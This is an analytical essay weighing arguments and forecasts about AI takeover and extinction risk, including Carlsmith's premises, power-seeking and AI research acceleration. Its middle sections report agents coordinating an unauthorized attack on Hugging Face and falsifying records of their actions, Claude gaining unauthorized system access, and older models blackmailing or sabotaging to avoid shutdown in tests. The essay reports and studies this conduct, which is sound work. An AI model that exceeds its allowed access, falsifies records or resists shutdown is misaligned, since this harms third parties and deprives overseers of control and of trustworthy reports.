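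Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI. Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. It could score well because its goals match its trainers' goals, or for many other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who had many children and produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. Those tastes served reproduction well enough until people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives.

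A superhuman system would also have options that its training never covered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to diverge from human ones at that point. People would be in its way, because they use resources and might switch it off or build a rival. They compare the resulting conflict to a chess game against a modern program, where a human player cannot predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome and the one easy prediction in a field that is otherwise hard to forecast. Their book tells one detailed story of extinction, which they offer only as a possibility.

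Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument withstands an important objection to older ones. Earlier writers often illustrated the danger with a machine that followed a badly worded instruction, such as one that was told to make paperclips and used up the planet making them. Critics replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant, and today's models usually do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the system may understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

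They also argue that a method for controlling superhuman AI has to work the first time a system is able to take over, because engineers will not get to learn from a failure. Earlier tests can only involve systems that are unable to take over, and those systems might behave well for that reason alone.

The book is more confident than its comparison with natural selection justifies. AI developers inspect their models and retrain the ones that go wrong, which has no equivalent in natural selection. The comparison is a good reason to think that training could produce the wrong goals, but a much weaker reason to think that it almost certainly will. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* suggests that the institute sincerely holds its view, but avoids hedging partly because it thinks the public is tired of careful wording and would respond to a blunt message.

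### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith used a similar argument to estimate the probability that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each, assuming that the earlier premises were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
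|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
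| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to five percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above ten percent, but he did not publish new figures for the six premises. Higher probabilities for the first two could explain part of the rise, since the product would be 9.9 percent if both were certain and the rest stayed the same.

Carlsmith put little weight on his total of five percent. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about one percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between one and ten percent depending on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Like Ord's one in six, the five percent covers more than technological apocalypse.

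Yudkowsky has called multiplying probabilities in this way the "multiple stage fallacy". People dislike giving very high probabilities, so adding premises lowers the product whatever the subject. Someone who never goes above 80 percent will get at most 26 percent from six premises and 11 percent from ten. Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge the fifth premise, they must suppose that AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, and a forecaster who still pictures today's world will guess too low. The catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false.

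Carlsmith accepted the last point and said he would add a percentage point or two for other routes. But some events do require several things to happen, and a forecaster who guesses the total directly can overlook that. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about five percent. The check is weak because he already knew the answer from the longer version. The bias can also make the estimate too high. Someone who lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80 percent chance, will conclude that doom is likely.

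The calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the last four premises close to certainty. If each of those were 95 percent and the first two kept Carlsmith's original figures, the combined probability would be 42 percent, and most of the remaining doubt would be about whether such AI gets built by 2070.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could break into software. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.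 METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly assumed the scoring program would check them. About seven percent of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to reasoning quoted in METR's report.

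METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Even so, the incident is good evidence for the second and third premises. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, yet hundreds of the agents planned and worked together for days to do it. The evidence for the fourth premise is more limited. As the premise predicts, the agents sought access, information and control over the records because these would help them pass the test. But their goal was a test score. They did not try to gain lasting influence over anyone, and the activity died down once many of their runs had ended.

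In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees it as a failure of ordinary security, in an essay by the science writer Philip Ball, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. In this view the AI was never out of control, because the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

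Better security would have stopped the attack, but weak security does not explain why the agents attempted it. In July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three similar cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

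OpenAI has also disclosed other misbehaviour by its agents. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Whether training produces the intended goals is partly a question of how a system behaves in new situations. Developers can train it to behave well in the cases they have thought of, but they also need it to behave well in cases they did not foresee. The evidence is mixed, and much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic.

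*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct older Claude models, which in fictional tests sometimes sabotaged a rival's research or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the good choice was right, the rate fell to about three percent.

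The researchers then tried training the model on examples in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These were much less like the tests, since the AI was not tempted to do anything itself. But a small set improved test results as much as a set 28 times larger that imitated the tests, and the model also did better in a broader automated audit. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

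Those results count against the idea that training can only teach a model to behave well when tested. The experiments also show how developers could fool themselves, because training directly on imitations of the tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. This training made misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Other encouraging evidence comes from *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Anthropic reported that Claude, working by itself, had found training methods that improved other models' scores on ten kinds of alignment failure without making the models less capable. The company also acknowledged that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure. A better score on a known kind of failure may not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

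Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, is less optimistic about training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that problems are becoming harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's newest model can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

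Lindsey and Kutasov's team can both be right, because some training carries over well and much of it does not. Neither can test whether good behaviour would carry over to a situation in which an AI system really could take control. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) says that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, slightly more than those of an average person, but he is still very worried about future systems.

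### Seeking power and winning it

A small example shows why power might help with almost any goal. Suppose an AI system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and later choose among nine others. If its goals rank the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90 percent chance that its favourite is one of the nine, which makes staying on the better choice. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved similar but more general theorems.

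Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that these theorems do not establish that real AI systems are likely to disempower people. One gap, visible in the example, is that training does not pick goals at random, and developers deliberately select against systems that resist being switched off. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking would help a great deal. Keeping one's options open is also very different from overthrowing humanity. Believers can reply that selection works only on the behaviour developers see, and that a system with long-term goals would have reason to behave well while they were watching. That worry is coherent, but it has to be supported by evidence about what training produces rather than by the theorems.

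Thorstad also disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement needs more research than the one before. Any step that cannot speed up, such as a slow experiment or the building of a factory, limits the pace of the whole process. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced much slower growth in what computers can do, such as how well they play chess.

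These are good reasons to doubt that AI would go from ordinary to overwhelming in days or weeks, but they are weaker against more gradual versions of the argument. If millions of copies of an AI system could do research, the work could advance even if each copy contributed less, although the bottlenecks would remain. Carlsmith's version does not depend on an explosion. Systems that improved steadily for decades could still pass human ability, and people might fail to correct them even as the damage increased.

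The fifth premise, that such a system could win, depends heavily on how capable it is. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Gus Skorburg (2026) argues that a sudden takeover is unlikely for now because the reliability of AI agents lags far behind their capability. An unreliable agent will fail at some steps of a long secret plan, and any one of those failures can ruin it. Skorburg does not expect this protection to last, because companies are working hard to make agents reliable.

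### Can people keep control anyway?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the most developed alternative to the whole argument. They expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, which they also call "normal" technologies, and they object to thinking of it as a separate species with its own interests. According to a summary of the paper, they argue that people's power comes more from their tools than from raw intelligence, and that the term "superintelligence" confuses a system's abilities with its power, since people can give a very able system little power.

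On that view, the third premise could be true without leading to disaster. Engineers have many ways to make dangerous machinery safe that do not depend on its goals. They can audit and monitor an AI system, build in automatic cut-offs, and give it only the access it needs for its task. Society can also prepare for failures so that no single one is fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these measures to have time to work because organizations adopt new technology slowly.

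The incidents of 2026 tested this position, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit several mistakes in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to accidents during pre-release development and testing. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

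But they think the main idea has held up. Known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were bad at hiding what they did, and the public found out and reacted fiercely while the systems were still far from able to cause serious harm. That fits their view that danger will grow continuously, giving people time to respond. They want governments to hold companies liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment, and that each danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, needs its own defences.

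This is a serious alternative, partly because it does not require solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. But its proponents say that control is also unsolved and will keep pace with AI only if companies invest enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The events of 2026 give some support to the second objection. The agents at OpenAI worked on falsifying the records that people would use to check on them, and there were so many records that the investigators needed other AI systems to read them. If written reasoning also becomes less informative, as Lindsey fears, people will know less about more capable systems.

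The sixth premise, about competition, matters because controlling AI takes time and money. Carlsmith says that a firm using safer methods may fall behind one that accepts more risk, and that a few reckless firms are enough to put pressure on the others. He also lists reasons for firms to be careful, including regulation, liability, bad publicity and fear for their own safety. In 2026 one of the leading companies neglected precautions that its critics considered basic, despite having good reason to avoid the embarrassment. But the public outcry and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier" suggest that early failures can make caution more attractive. Nobody yet knows whether competition or the reasons for caution will have the stronger effect.

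### Ball's objection to the story

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that critics should challenge those terms instead of arguing about probabilities. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, which makes their products sound both wonderful and deadly. Journalists then treat a worried engineer as an authority on the fate of humanity. They did not ask how Hubinger arrived at his estimate of more than ten percent, which Ball thinks was "plucked out of thin air".

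He is also concerned about responsibility, because reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" drew attention away from the people who had switched off the safeguards. Talk of extinction may help to sell AI, and it can distract from existing harms such as fraud, deepfakes and sexual images of children. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident. Ball was right to find this answer inadequate, since the agents' attack on one company leaves most of the seven premises unproved.

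Much of this is fair criticism of the public debate, and Ball does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of bad faith. It is weaker as criticism of the argument itself. Carlsmith's numbers are subjective, but he explained where each came from, so a reader can reject one and see what changes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the case for years from outside the AI companies. Even if the companies profit from the story, that does not make any of the premises false. Governments can punish fraud and require better control of AI agents at the same time.

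Mitchell's point about the off switch comes closer to answering the premises, but it applies to the systems of 2026. The operators could have stopped those agents if they had been watching. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that would notice the switch and avoid giving anyone a reason to use it.

### Losing control without a takeover

Skorburg expects the slower harm to come from the effort to make AI reliable, as organizations rebuild human work around what AI can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest account of how that could end in catastrophe. Its argument does not depend on AI rebelling or plotting in secret, so several of the objections above do not apply to it.

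Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. Consumers can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. Consumers can pay for it because they also do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. The economy mostly serves people because people do most of the work and most of the buying.

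If AI systems did nearly all work more cheaply than people, wages would stop connecting the economy to human needs. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to acquire, and firms would have less reason to teach them, which would speed up the replacement. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

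People might try to use one institution to protect their influence over another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. But companies growing rich from AI could use their wealth to influence both the laws and public opinion. Bad governments in the past still needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which limited how badly they could treat these people and helped bring some of those governments down. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be permanent because they fear this limit would disappear. Giving every AI system the goals its owner intended would not solve the problem, because the owners would still be competing.

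Human disempowerment by AI could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on income from shares or from the state, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for them. Only absolute disempowerment could end in a technological apocalypse as defined in this report.

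*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that scenarios of this kind assume that AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is doubtful because the process would be slow and partly visible. Voters would still have power in the early stages, when rising unemployment would give them the most reason to use it. They could tax AI companies heavily, give every citizen a share in them, or reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each country and company would fear falling behind if it acted alone, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their case for the later stages relies on economic theory because no society has ever been able to do without most of its workers.

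## The claim that AI catastrophe is only years away

In the autumn of 2026, several prominent researchers gave dates only a few years away for outcomes that earlier writers had mostly placed somewhere in this century. They differ on what they expect to happen as well as when.

The nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The term means roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028,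 but neither forecast is about catastrophe.

Paul Christiano opened his November lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover doesn't require that.

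Of these forecasters, only Hubinger gave a figure for extinction. In September, he posted an estimate of more than ten percent within a decade. Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. The Chinese news site TMTPost reported that he was giving a personal view and was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve their successors.

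| Forecaster | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that could replace all human AI researchers | End of 2027 | "Likely" |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One year | About 1 in 3 without a slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | About 50% at full speed |
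| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

Christiano gave the two one-year figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026). If the risk were constant from year to year, his coin-flip estimate would mean about 21 percent a year, and Hubinger's ten percent about one percent a year. Ord's one in six per century is under 0.2 percent a year.

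### What METR measured at Anthropic

One investigation influenced the AI Futures Project's new dates more than anything else. Anthropic invited METR, the group that examined the Hugging Face attack, to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks there, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

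METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

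Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on that number, but outsiders cannot check it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

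There is some reason to trust the finding anyway, because people close to the subject had expected less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger fears.)

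### How a faster pace could feed on itself

An intelligence explosion can keep going only if research speeds up by more than new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in twelve months. If each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than five years, so ability would rise ever faster until it hit some other limit. If each takes 20 percent more time, progress slows even though AI helps with the research. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

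Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in this investigation and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

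Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of improvement is proportional to:

√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, improving AI methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

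The AI Futures Project worked from a lower figure than METR's two, because it counted only the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. It estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. It then dated the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (judgement about research) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
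| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which better software alone sustains the feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

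The full model gave a later date when the forecasters also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, because this requirement implied slower growth than in most of the runs they had kept.

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but they are far from independent because they rely on data from one company over a short period. If METR has overestimated the effect of AI, several of them will be too early. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may overstate how much AI speeds up their work. They also say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

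### Was AI the cause?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that computing power for experiments is probably about as important a cause as AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a big part of the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, experimental computing power at twice its trend level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

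Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports, which came from polls on the messaging service Slack. Employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work, and METR treated their answers as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models.

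OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI makes a researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The question also leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but that omission does not easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

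METR had doubts about this kind of evidence before the November report. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing, and cited earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

Data from inside other companies also suggest slower progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts of "time horizons" with results on real work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, at an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about twelve and nine minutes.

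Those horizons are short partly because they require 80 percent reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's data that agents completed without help 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one category. Such an agent can save a researcher a lot of time but may still be a poor replacement for one.

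Naam discusses two replies that could each explain part of the gap: Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But Tadepalli points out that Google has recently caught up with its rivals' public models, even though its internal models had seemed weaker. That would be surprising if AI's help with research now decided which company led.

The sceptics give good reasons to doubt a tenfold boost to researchers, but much weaker reasons to think that automated research is far away. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity. Whether such AI arrives in 2027 or 2029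 makes little difference to the claim that it is "only years away".

### Dates that keep moving

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the breakthrough they described. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 percent chance of happening, ranged from 2028 to 2032. A median can fall later than the most likely year when a forecaster also sees a substantial chance that progress takes decades.

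In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a summer post by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give median dates for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

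| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November 2026 both men expected the superhuman researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

People should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and this group has published its reasons each time. It had said it would revise in both directions. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that the coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The November forecast therefore shifted the emphasis considerably but did not contradict what either had said.

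The forecasters' reasons for revising their dates show how much the dates depend on judgement. In April, a new Claude model impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. By August the forecasters had conceded that their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew which horizon would be enough or whether any would. They added two other methods, found that all three gave similar dates, and felt "somewhat more confident".

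Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of theirs, had implied a less than four percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusions.

Someone who trusted that four percent should have doubted METR's estimate as well as the model. Suppose METR had a one-in-ten chance of reporting such a speed-up when none had happened, and was certain to report a real one. A forecaster who started at four percent should then have ended at about 29 percent. Lifland and colleagues moved much further because they decided their model had been wrong. They may be right, but if so, the model offers little support for the next date.

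Three revisions in the same direction also suggest that the group had been reacting too slowly to fast progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, likewise thought her own forecast had been much too conservative. In January 2026 she had guessed that by the end of the year the best AI would complete about half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, METR already put that task length at about 12 hours, though its estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because its tests had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to be informative.

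Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, finds that most forecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but the forecasts covered only the next year or two of AI progress, and none tested whether AI would take over its own development.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts honestly, but its method still cannot fix a date to within a few years. Its median for the coder moved about two years in the eight months to August, and two of its forecasters, using the same data and model, still differed by more than two years. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions went in the right direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and he worries that some people now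 expect full superintelligence that year.

### Sixty years of AI dates

Researchers have underestimated how long advances in AI would take before. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous online collection, begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The same year I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

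Simon and Moravec were leaders in their fields, and they still got their dates wrong. But a collection of wrong predictions cannot show how often such predictions are wrong. Even a complete record could not show how close human-level AI is, because every predicted date that passes before it exists is a failure. The list of failures would look the same in 2026 whether such AI was one year away or a hundred.

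*How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), a larger study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of AI from a database of 257. Over a third placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. That is a sign of guesswork, because forecasters who were measuring progress would tend to give shorter waits as AI approached.

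Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict technological breakthroughs will arrive just in time for them to benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates tended to fall around each person's seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later relied on anecdotal evidence when he named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

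Strictly read, the law implies that forecasters expect AI at the very end of their lives. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern, since many of the 95 dates fell well before the forecaster's expected death and many fell well after it. The law also would not explain the current forecasts, because Christiano, Kokotajlo and Lifland are decades younger than seventy.

The current forecasts also do not fit the older habit of placing AI about twenty years ahead. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected to wait about four years for an automated coder. Eleven months later he expected something more advanced within about a year. His predicted dates are moving earlier, which could mean that he is responding to real progress or that he is overreacting to it. Simon had no comparable measurements to respond to in 1965.

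### From capable AI to catastrophe

Even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a catastrophe need not follow soon afterwards. Mowshowitz separates the time until AI reaches some ability from the time until it changes the physical world, until people can no longer alter the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills humanity in 2030, more than two years after it becomes superintelligent. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

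Tadepalli thinks the forecast may fail at an earlier step, the one from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR's investigation covered only the automation of AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that the first milestone leads fairly directly to the second.

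AI has so far sped up research without creating much risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, although METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The worry is about later models and how little time people would have to deal with them.

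Christiano gives the fullest argument for why catastrophe might follow quickly. He expects developers to lose control of what they are building at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, for reasons like those in the seven-premise argument. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Developers could respond by holding the system back, but he thinks their security is too weak to stop a rival country such as China from stealing it or the methods behind it. After such a theft, developers who slowed down would fall behind their rival. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice the trouble in time.

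If developers press ahead, he estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and significantly more than a ten percent chance of takeover in the same period. If nearly all of that danger comes from superintelligence, his estimates imply that the arrival of superintelligence would bring a greater than 30 percent chance of takeover within the year. Nobody has observed either event, so these estimates depend on his reasoning about each step.

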